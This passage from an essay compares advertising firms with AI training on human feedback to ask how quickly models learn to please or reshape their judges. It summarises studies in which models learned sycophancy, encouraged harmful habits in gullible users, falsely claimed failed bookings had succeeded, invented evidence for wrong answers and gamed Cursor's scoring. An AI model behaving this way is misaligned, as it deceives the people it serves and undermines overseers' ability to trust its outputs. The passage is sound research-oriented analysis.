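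A reward model is frozen if nobody updates it during that last stage. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be its score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. Training adjusts the AI to raise the average of *r* without changing *r* itself, so an answer scored on its own gets no extra reward for making a reader more lenient.

Such training does reward exploiting a judge. If the original raters preferred confident prose, the reward model has probably learned to score it highly. Gradient pressure, the push from many small updates toward whatever scores well, then moves the AI toward confident prose. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common way to study the problem without paying for human ratings, in which a large reward model stands in for human raters and a smaller one learns to imitate it. If both stay fixed while an AI is trained to score well with the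 smaller one, any gap that opens between their scores must come from exploitation, because neither judge has changed.

Freezing the reward model removes a reward for shaping readers, but they can still stop asking for sources as a side effect of reading confident prose. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence incentives, because their definition requires only that the best-scoring behavior change people compared with inaction. The comparison with firms, though, depends on whether the AI gains from the change itself. A firm can see which campaigns sell and repeat them, but a frozen reward model gives an AI no signal about its effect on readers, so training does not make it steadily better at lowering their standards.

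Raters can also change their minds while reading a single answer. Carroll and colleagues compare standard training on human feedback to the final-reward rule, because people rate an answer after reading all of it. An answer that flatters them or hides its faults may win them over before they rate it. The reward model then learns to score such answers highly, and it keeps doing so after it is frozen.

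### Long episodes

An AI can gain reward later by changing a person's judgment now if training adds up rewards over a long episode, meaning a stretch of activity treated as one unit. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives the example of a robot that works at the door of a party and later at the bar. At the door, it is supposed to give wristbands only to adults. At the bar, it earns reward by selling drinks to people with wristbands, so it learns to give everyone a wristband. Unlike an advertiser, the robot changes who is allowed to buy rather than who wants to, but both give something up early to sell more later. If the robot's work at the door and at the bar were separate episodes, the later sales would give it no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

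A conversation can work the same way. Suppose a user rates every reply and training adds up the ratings. If early replies make the user less demanding, later replies get higher ratings, as in Bob's case.

An AI can gain by changing the user even when its reward model is frozen. If the reward model reads the whole conversation, it can have learned that people who have received twenty smooth answers approve more readily of the next one. Its predictions then change as the user does, even though its parameters are fixed. Freezing the reward model therefore prevents the AI from gaining by changing that model, but it prevents gains from changing the user only if episodes are short or the scores don't reflect how earlier replies affected the user.

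*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to get useful foresight without long-horizon training. Developers train the AI one step at a time, and each step's reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves future prospects. The AI can learn to lay groundwork, but it earns reward only for groundwork whose benefits the overseer can see. The method does not protect against some simpler ways of gaming a single step, which its designers consider easier to fix. It also gives the overseer's forecasts more weight in training, so it depends on those forecasts staying sound.

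### Repeated rounds of rating and retraining

Developers can refine a reward model with further human feedback on the updated AI, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a fast version, in which an algorithm produces two responses to each of 64 prompts, a simulator chooses between each pair, and the algorithm adjusts the AI and repeats. If people made the choices instead, they could arrive at each new round having already read the AI's earlier output. Raters also change for other reasons, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that their preferences can shift while they label a long series of examples.

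The judge can be a reward model instead of a person. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents a method that updates the reward model after every batch, using the AI's own responses. If the reward model overrates a bad response, that response could help train its next version.

In all these methods, an update usually rewards the AI only for its current scores. If an answer makes the raters more lenient, the benefit comes in a later round, and the update then reinforces whatever the AI is doing at that point. This seems to imply that ordinary training can never find such a strategy.

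Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this conclusion is premature. They noted that an AI trained on human feedback could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. They call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would raise performance, and "hidden" if it is present but the learning method doesn't tend to teach the AI the behavior. Changing the learning method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if performance is measured the same way.

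To test this, they built a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate, although steady cooperation earns half a point more per round than steady defection. Simple short-horizon learners almost always defected, as expected.

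Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but in large populations many came to cooperate. Learners that had been cooperating were already receiving the benefits when scores were compared, so their copies spread.

Even without selection among learners, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores and the learner overestimates the value of cooperating.

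Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. By design, showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Selection among recommenders made predictions improve faster, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, which suggests weak systems may pass a test that stronger ones would fail. The simulation assumes users are easy to influence, so it cannot show how large the effect would be among real readers.

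As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperated, the next one to arrive got the benefit. Free riding discourages sellers in the same way. Moving the learners removed most of the cooperation in the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

A developer who tries several versions of an AI on users for a month and keeps the one with the best ratings is also selecting over a period in which users can change. Carroll and colleagues describe a related process in recommender systems. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its predicted effect on the length of the user's whole session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but its predictions come from sessions that its own earlier choices helped to produce. Each retraining updates the predictions to reflect how the latest version behaves later in the session, and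 the next version builds on that. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough predictions and a stable environment, this process converges to the same result as long-horizon training. Actual systems may never reach that point, because their predictions are noisy and users change for many reasons.

### Planning ahead in deployment

An agent that plans may find a strategy that training never rewarded. If it has learned to seek approval over the coming months and can predict how its manager's standards will respond to its work, it can work out whether the later gains in approval exceed the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues model an AI that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. The AI leaves Bob alone if it looks one step ahead but converts him if it looks three steps ahead.

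The model assumes the agent's goal. It does not show that training on short episodes would produce an AI that cares about approval months later, and a frozen reward model does not directly reward that concern. The worry about planning therefore needs separate evidence about the goals that trained systems pursue.

### The horizon of a firm

A firm keeps some customers for years and adds up what they spend, so its position is close to real-time reward with a long horizon. Customers pay according to their tastes at the time of each purchase, including any the firm has changed.

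Suppose a campaign costs a firm *c* per customer and then brings in *g* more each month the customer returns. If the customer has a 90 percent chance of returning each month, the firm can expect nine further months of business, so the campaign pays if *c* is less than 9*g*. With a 50 percent chance, the firm can expect only one further month. The more likely customers are to leave, the less reason a firm has to invest in changing their tastes. When an AI's training scores each answer separately, no later steps count toward that score, so no future gain can make up for even a small loss on the current answer.

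Long horizons can also discourage influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes users' trust in the site, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also construct a case in which influence greatly reduces reward at first, then greatly increases it, then gradually wears off. In that case, influence is worthwhile only over horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A long horizon thus discourages influence that people come to resent, but not influence that leaves them content.

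The comparison with firms probably overstates how strongly short-horizon training pushes an AI to shape its overseers, because firms collect the later gains and this kind of training mostly does not count them. Such training can still reward exploiting a judge, because that gain comes within a single answer. The difference from firms narrows as developers train AI over longer tasks with the same user, or keep choosing the versions that users rate best after months of use.

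## Advertising studies: how slowly firms learn what persuades

To repeat its successful campaigns, a firm has to know which ones raised sales. Economists studying sales records have found that large firms often don't know, and that many keep paying for advertising that loses money. An AI in training, by contrast, can get a score for every answer. If firms have been slow to change people's wants because they learn slowly, a faster learner could change them more than the firms' record suggests.

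### Television advertising for 288 brands

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks and beer, from 2010 to 2014. They combined weekly sales at about 12,700 American stores with estimates of how many households in each local television market saw each brand's commercials.

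Firms advertise where and when they expect people to buy, so comparing weeks of heavy and light advertising would be misleading. The researchers instead used chance differences in advertising that arise from how firms buy airtime. Firms buy as much as 80 percent of it well in advance, often through agencies that buy in bulk, and a firm that wants more later has to take whatever slots are left. A brand may run more commercials in one city than in another only because a cheap slot was free there that week. The researchers compared each store with itself over time, allowing for prices, the season and national trends. They got nearly the same results when they compared stores in neighboring counties with different television markets.

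An advertising elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. Shapiro and colleagues counted sales for up to a year after a commercial ran, assuming its effect shrinks by a tenth each week. The mean elasticity was 0.023 and the median was 0.014, so 10 percent more advertising raises the median brand's sales by about 0.14 percent. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

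The median brand in the sample sold about $341 million a year, and the median television budget was $10.5 million. A brand with those sales and that budget would pay about $1.05 million for 10 percent more advertising and sell about $480,000 more. If 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales were profit, it would get back about $143,000, a loss of 86 percent. An ordinary week's advertising lost money for more than 80 percent of the brands. Only about a third seem to have done better than they would have with no television advertising, though most of those estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

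The firms kept overspending even though they could buy the same data as the researchers. Shapiro and colleagues offer three explanations, which they also discussed with managers. Managers and consultants may exaggerate the benefits of advertising because they could lose their jobs if a campaign turned out to be unprofitable. Firms may also start with so much faith in advertising that a disappointing estimate does little to change their minds. And their own estimates may be too high, because firms choose to run campaigns when conditions are good, which makes it hard to isolate a campaign's effect. Sensible, honest managers could make either of the last two mistakes, since good evidence about advertising is expensive.

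Firms do not seem to have become more persuasive with practice either. In the 1980s, researchers randomly varied which commercials households saw and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products, about twice the later figure. Shapiro and colleagues take the difference as a sign that television advertising may have become less effective.

Such small effects may arise because firms cannot tell what works, in which case an AI that learns faster might persuade much better. But they may also arise because established tastes are hard to change, and a faster learner would then soon meet the same resistance. Sales records alone cannot settle which explanation is right, but experiments show how little firms can tell about what works.

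### How many people it takes to measure a return

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages showed online advertisements to randomly selected people. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. Even so, the median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide. If an interval that wide is centered on breaking even, the firm cannot rule out a 50 percent loss or a 50 percent profit on the campaign.

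The trouble is that spending varies so much from person to person. In a given week most customers buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of sales, a measure of how widely they vary, is often ten times the average. An experiment compares people who could see the ads with people who could not, and each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of sales and δ is the difference the firm hopes to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the ads raise sales by 5 percent. If σ is ten times average sales, then σ/δ is 10/0.05, or 200, and each group needs about 627,000 people. A difference half as large would require four times as many.

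*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the same study, describes a typical retail campaign. Over two weeks, customers spent an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales was profit. For that campaign, the formula gives these numbers.

| What the retailer wants to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People in each group |
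|---|---|---|
| Breaking even from having no effect | 28 cents | 1.1 million |
| A 50 percent return from breaking even | 14 cents | 4.5 million |
| A 10 percent return from breaking even | 2.8 cents | 110 million |
| A 5 percent return from breaking even | 1.4 cents | 450 million |

The sample required in the last row is larger than the population of the United States. Predicting customers' spending from their past purchases reduces the noise, but helps only about as much as doubling the sample. Lewis and Rao found that only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could reliably detect a 10 percent return.

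### Firms that test and firms that don't

Many firms have relied on a cheaper method than experiments, comparing the purchases of people who had seen an ad with those of people who had not. In 2008 the president of comScore, a company that supplies data to online advertisers, wrote in the Harvard Business Review that measuring an ad's effect on online sales in this way was "straightforward."

Targeting makes it misleading to compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 of profit. The ad pays for itself if it wins one extra customer for every 6,000 people who see it. But if the firm shows it to people who were already one percentage point more likely to buy, a firm relying on this comparison will wrongly attribute 60 customers to the ad for every one it won.

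Even without deliberate targeting, people who see an ad differ from people who don't. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, give an example from Yahoo, where they had worked. On the day a national brand advertised on Yahoo's site, people who saw the ad made about twice as many brand-related searches as usual. But so did a control group who saw an unrelated ad, because people who see any ad on a given day are online and tend to be doing more of everything. The brand's ad raised searches by only 5.1 percent.

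eBay discovered how expensive such mistakes can be. It had been paying search engines to place links to its site above the ordinary results, and Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, reported what it learned from switching some of these ads off. Ads on searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes," had no measurable short-term benefit, since most of the people who clicked them would otherwise have clicked the free link below. For other searches, eBay varied its advertising by region. Lewis and Rao, discussing an early version of the study, report that these ads accounted for an estimated 0.44 percent of sales, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and lost 68 percent of their cost. According to Lewis and colleagues, eBay had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year.

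The press covered the result widely, but few other firms acted on it. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, examined five years of bids for search advertising. About 11 percent of firms in eBay's position, with no competitors advertising on searches for their names, stopped buying ads on those searches. Some of the others may have feared that a competitor would take the empty space. But firms also ran no more experiments than before, although the coverage had shown how easy and valuable experiments were.

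Lewis and Rao describe the "selective pressure" on advertising budgets as weak, meaning a firm can be badly wrong about advertising and still survive. They compared similar firms within industries such as fast food, car rental and online brokerage, and found that some spent more than five times the share of revenue on advertising that others did. Firms that try many campaigns and keep the ones that sell may therefore be rarer than the argument from firms assumes.

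Poor measurement also helps employees who buy advertising impress their bosses. Lewis and Rao consider an employee whose bonus depends on how profitable the manager believes a campaign was. The employee can report good results and leave out bad ones, and the manager may suspect this but cannot tell what is missing. The employee is exploiting a judge who was never able to check the results properly. Advertising staff may have been better at persuading a few managers, whom they could get to know, than at persuading the public. If so, weak advertising results offer little reassurance about an AI whose overseers are few and cannot easily check its work.

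### Changes too slow to measure

These studies mostly measure sales of established brands, and the experiments cover only short periods. Galbraith was concerned with a slower process in which people come to want kinds of goods they had not wanted before.

Experimenters have a good statistical reason to stop early. Each extra week of data adds about as much noise as the week before, but usually less of the ad's effect. Lewis and Rao show that another week makes the result clearer only if its expected effect is more than half the average of the earlier weeks. If an ad raises sales by 5 percent in the first week and 2 percent in the second, the third week is worth including only if its expected effect is above 1.75 percent. Half of the campaigns they studied lasted two weeks or less. A tiny effect that lasted ten years could be worth more to a firm than the initial jump in sales, but an experiment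 that stops early would almost certainly miss it.

Shapiro and colleagues allowed for effects lasting up to a year, but their method misses slow national changes for another reason. It removes any nationwide change in a brand's sales in a given month, because many things besides advertising could have caused it. If decades of commercials have made Americans fonder of soft drinks, the method would miss that too. The researchers did check whether a brand's commercials helped or hurt its largest competitor. The effects varied widely but centered on zero, so one brand's advertising did not generally increase the other's sales. This check does not cover sellers such as De Beers, which promoted a whole category of product for years.

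The small elasticities are good evidence that most packaged-goods firms gain little from running more commercials, but they don't show much about whether advertising creates tastes over decades. If it does, firms have had little reliable feedback about which campaigns created those tastes, and so little chance to get steadily better at creating them.

### Training a language model on clicks

Firms have begun to learn about persuasion much as AI systems learn to please their raters. Software has long chosen among existing ads by how often people click on them, and training can now change what the ads say. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, trained a language model called AdLlama to write ads that attract clicks. Meta used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever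 earns a high score.

AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's ad, and the advertiser decides which ones to use. Meta trained it with the standard human-feedback method, but used the clicks of thousands of Facebook users in place of the opinions of paid raters. Advertisers had often run several versions of an ad that differed only in wording. Meta paired these versions, noted which one in each pair got more clicks per view, and trained a reward model on the results. It then trained AdLlama to write ads that the reward model scored highly.

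The training algorithm tried to make the average value of

score − β × (departure from the starting model) − α × (length of the ad)

as large as possible, where α and β are fixed weights. The penalty for departure discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Meta added the penalty for length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly assigned each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected examples. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7 percent more clicks per view, or about 3.3 clicks per hundred views instead of 3.1. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time (*p* = 0.0296). The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from less than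 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, which suggests they preferred what it wrote.

The trial compared two AI models, so it cannot show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do. The gain was modest, but it came from a small model and a single round of training on old data. Jiang and colleagues suggest also training the model on the results of its own ads, which could help it discover styles that no advertiser had tried. Later rounds of training would then use clicks from people who had already seen the model's earlier ads.

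### From clicks to wants

Someone who is already looking for running shoes may click on an ad for them without wanting them any more than before, so a click doesn't show that the ad changed what the person wants. Jiang and colleagues treat clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are rarer and therefore much noisier. At AdLlama's click rates, detecting a 6.7 percent improvement in clicks takes about 110,000 views of each version, by the sample-size formula. If one click in fifty led to a purchase, detecting the same improvement in purchases would take about 5.6 million views of each.

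Counting clicks can also miss most of an ad's effect. In an experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, with about 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer, online ads seemed to raise sales by almost 5 percent. An estimated 93 percent of the effect came from purchases in physical stores, and 78 percent came from people who saw the ads but never clicked. A model may therefore become very good at winning clicks while becoming only slightly better at selling.

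AdLlama's reward model was frozen and scored each ad separately, so training rewarded exploiting people's existing tastes rather than changing them. A system trained on the same people's purchases over many months would gain from changing what they want, but the noise that makes it hard for advertisers to learn what persuades would slow its learning too.

The firms Galbraith wrote about were slower than an AI could be at learning to exploit weaknesses people already have, because they had no frequent signals to train on. Firms now have such signals, including clicks, and can train on them as AI developers do. The record of the earlier firms therefore understates how quickly a supplier with such a signal could find what wins approval. Ratings of an AI's answers are an even better signal than clicks, because they directly measure the approval the AI is trying to win, while clicks don't directly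 measure the sales an advertiser wants. Frequent ratings of single answers are less useful for learning to change people's standards over months or years.

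## Training experiments: how fast models learn to please a judge

A model in training gets its scores far sooner than an advertiser gets sales results. Experiments since 2024 show how quickly models learn from those scores to win approval, and under what conditions they do so without improving their work.

### Gradient pressure, step by step

Most of these experiments repeat the same cycle.

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt. Chance plays a part in its choice of words, so the answers differ.
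2. A person, a reward model or another AI scores each answer.
3. The training software calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of each answer. It then shifts all the parameters slightly, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model answers new prompts, and the cycle starts again.

Training can teach a model to flatter even if nobody knows why its answers scored well. If raters slightly favor flattery, the effects of other differences between answers mostly cancel out over thousands of examples, while the small effects of flattery add up.

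Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's answers flatter the user, and these answers score *d* higher on average than the rest. One training step changes *p* by roughly

η × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*,

where η is the size of the step. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar condition for agreement with users' beliefs. Whether training at first raises or lowers agreement depends on whether the answers that agree score higher, on average, than those that don't.

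If η*d* is 0.01, a model that flatters in 1 percent of its answers will do so in about 2.7 percent after 100 steps, 59 percent after 500 and more than 99 percent after 1,000. Growth is slow at first because training can reinforce flattery only when the model produces it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one Meta used for AdLlama, can stop the growth early.

Human raters seem to supply only a small *d*. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties. In another, the two figures were almost equal. The preference was also often strongest where the user was right.

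AI judges can also add pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness. Some of these instructions had the judge mark down answers that "challenge the user's position." The researchers trained a small model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favored the opposite value. Models in the first group inappropriately agreed with users more often than those in the second. The gap was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 points after 250 and 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the experiment is better evidence that the pressure accumulates than of how much pressure developers usually create.

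### Millions of scores in two days

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a large Llama model partly to win heart reactions from users of the company's chatbot. A run took about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, and each example was the best of four candidate answers. The reward models therefore scored about 5 million answers in one or two days, whereas forty years of quarterly sales figures for a brand contain only 160 numbers.

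Users supplied the underlying feedback much more slowly. The reward model learned from a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, so collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. Training is fast because the reward model can then predict hearts for answers no user has seen. Han and colleagues caution that slower signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict.

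*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a shorter loop at Cursor, whose AI model writes computer code. Cursor releases the model, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. At that pace, it could make more than 400 updates while a firm waits for one quarterly sales figure. The reactions are noisy, as sales are, so each update needs a very large number of them.

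### Learning which users to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of where this pressure can lead. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that, after safety training, behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if a thumbs-down. They then updated the model on both and collected new conversations.

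They tried four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to keep up a harmful habit and liked replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them, even in drug use or violence.
- **Booking.** The booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- **Advice.** Users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Those who tried it had a good time and rated later replies higher, and the model learned to leave out the dangers.
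- **Politics.** Users liked agreement, and the model learned to agree with extreme views.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The researchers saw the same pattern in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users did. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the model still targeted them when the researchers removed that clue.

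A seller with one message can't do this, because the message has to suit the average buyer. Suppose flattery gains *g* from each person who likes it and loses *l* with each person who doesn't. If a fraction *v* of people like it, flattering everyone pays only when

*v* × *g* > (1 − *v*) × *l*.

At 2 percent, the gain from each person who likes flattery has to be more than 49 times the loss from each person who doesn't. A model that can recognize the people who like flattery can flatter only them, so it gains from them and loses nothing with the rest. If it can only guess, the same formula applies to each person, with *v* as the probability that this person likes flattery.

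Diverse tastes therefore give less protection against such a model than against an advertiser. People who dislike a commercial still see it, and they can complain or warn others. The 98 percent in the therapy setting received only good advice, so they had nothing to warn anyone about. Public tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference either.

Targeting requires the model to tell people apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can't. They trained a chatbot to be empathetic with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

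Before training, the model told 34 percent of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of validation-seekers among the training users. When half the users sought validation, the change was visible after 30 steps, or fewer than 4,000 conversations. Asking for honesty helped little, as the share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who made no request. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it became more likely to tell both groups that they were not in the wrong.

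When Zhang and colleagues told the model each user's goal during training, it sided with users who wanted validation at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals.

Under the one-message formula, a minority's taste shouldn't determine the tone everyone gets if the majority dislikes that tone enough. But the model rarely challenged users during training, so it had few chances to earn a higher score that way. Other users' tastes restrain a model only if training includes answers that would satisfy them.

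Even without further training, models adjust their answers to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 21.4. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### When people judge answers under time pressure

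Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's work before and after it was trained on human feedback or an imitation of it. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge a program. The models had about 7 billion parameters.

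| Task and source of the training score | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests the students tended to try. The evaluators judged both versions of the models without knowing which was which, and they worked at least as hard on the later version's answers. The evaluators became worse at spotting errors because the answers had changed, so this is a case of models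 exploiting a judge.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a reanalysis published in ICLR Blogposts, poses a serious challenge to these results. Micah Carroll, who worked on the simulated-user study, advised on it. The reanalysis found that Wen and colleagues had cut the reading passages so short during training that, in about 87 percent of cases, the model didn't have enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward models weren't given any of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

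The reanalysis repeated the training for one of the two reading setups, with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Going back to shortened stories removed most of this gain, but the model still didn't learn to trade accuracy for reward, which suggests the original result was fragile. The reanalysis did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, since human judges are often short of time too.

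The human evaluations still show that people can accept more wrong answers from a model whose training judge could not check the facts, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. As in the argument from firms, much depends on which way of succeeding is easier. When the model and its judge could both read the story, answering correctly was a good way to raise the score, and the model learned to do it.

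Like a judge who cannot check a model's answers, buyers often cannot check what they are told. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of a model's answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

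One remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) describes training models on ratings that judges give after seeing a simulated outcome. In its human study, participants decided whether to buy a product on a model's advice and rated the advice. They then learned more about the outcome, rated the advice again and chose whether to keep the product. On tasks outside the training domain, models trained on delayed ratings did better on every measure than models trained on immediate ratings. Shops get the same kind of delayed feedback when buyers return a disappointing product.

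### Larger models and real users

Han and colleagues tested their Llama models on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version. A version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more hearts than the ordinary version, and one with a larger weight received 28 percent more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. Its helpfulness and safety scores also fell.

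The Meta results confirm that models also learn to exploit feedback from real people, and on a much larger scale. They suggest a limit to the simulated results, since the changes were far milder than encouraging drug use. Perhaps this is because the same training rewarded helpfulness and safety, and because few real users reward the worst behavior.

At Cursor, the model learned to exploit two gaps in the scoring system. The company threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems.

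Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code are "less forgiving" than a simulation. This argument is plausible when a program visibly fails, but less reassuring when users enjoy the behavior or don't notice it.

### What a fixed judge cannot show

In most of these experiments, the reward model stayed the same during training, or the simulated users started each conversation afresh. Such experiments can show that a model exploits a judge, but not that it lastingly changes an overseer's standards. Williams and colleagues similarly chose the term "feedback gaming" because their model exploited flaws in users' feedback rather than changing users' preferences in a deeper, lasting way.

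Their advice setting comes closest to overseer shaping, because what the model said early in a conversation could affect how the user rated it later. But the researchers wrote this effect into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, since theory predicts more manipulation when later ratings count. They found no significant increase, but the training was unstable, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

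Cursor's users work with one version of the model after another, and their standards could drift. Between versions, they kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These published measures can't show whether standards drifted, because both would also improve if users became less demanding.

A direct test would measure how many errors people catch in the same flawed answers before and after several months of working with a model, and compare the change with that of people who worked without it. If people caught half the errors at first, detecting a fall to 45 percent would take about 1,570 independent judgments in each group, according to the sample-size formula for advertising experiments. That is far less data than a typical advertising experiment needs.

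### Training the behavior away

Developers can also use training to remove bad behavior, but Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they tried. Adding standard safety examples to the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It also improved the model's scores on publicly available safety tests, which could have given developers false confidence. The researchers also had another AI veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

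Stronger and more recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of small models. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and deception (stating something the model knows to be false). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods had the small model write answers that resisted the user's mistake, then trained it on those answers.

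For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while 28 human researchers closed 20 percent. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favors the agents. Progress on sycophancy looks smaller. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of their system on that failure, the complete version closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

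They also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on it for about 60 hours and, with about 2,400 training examples, raised its score on an audit of the ten failures to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

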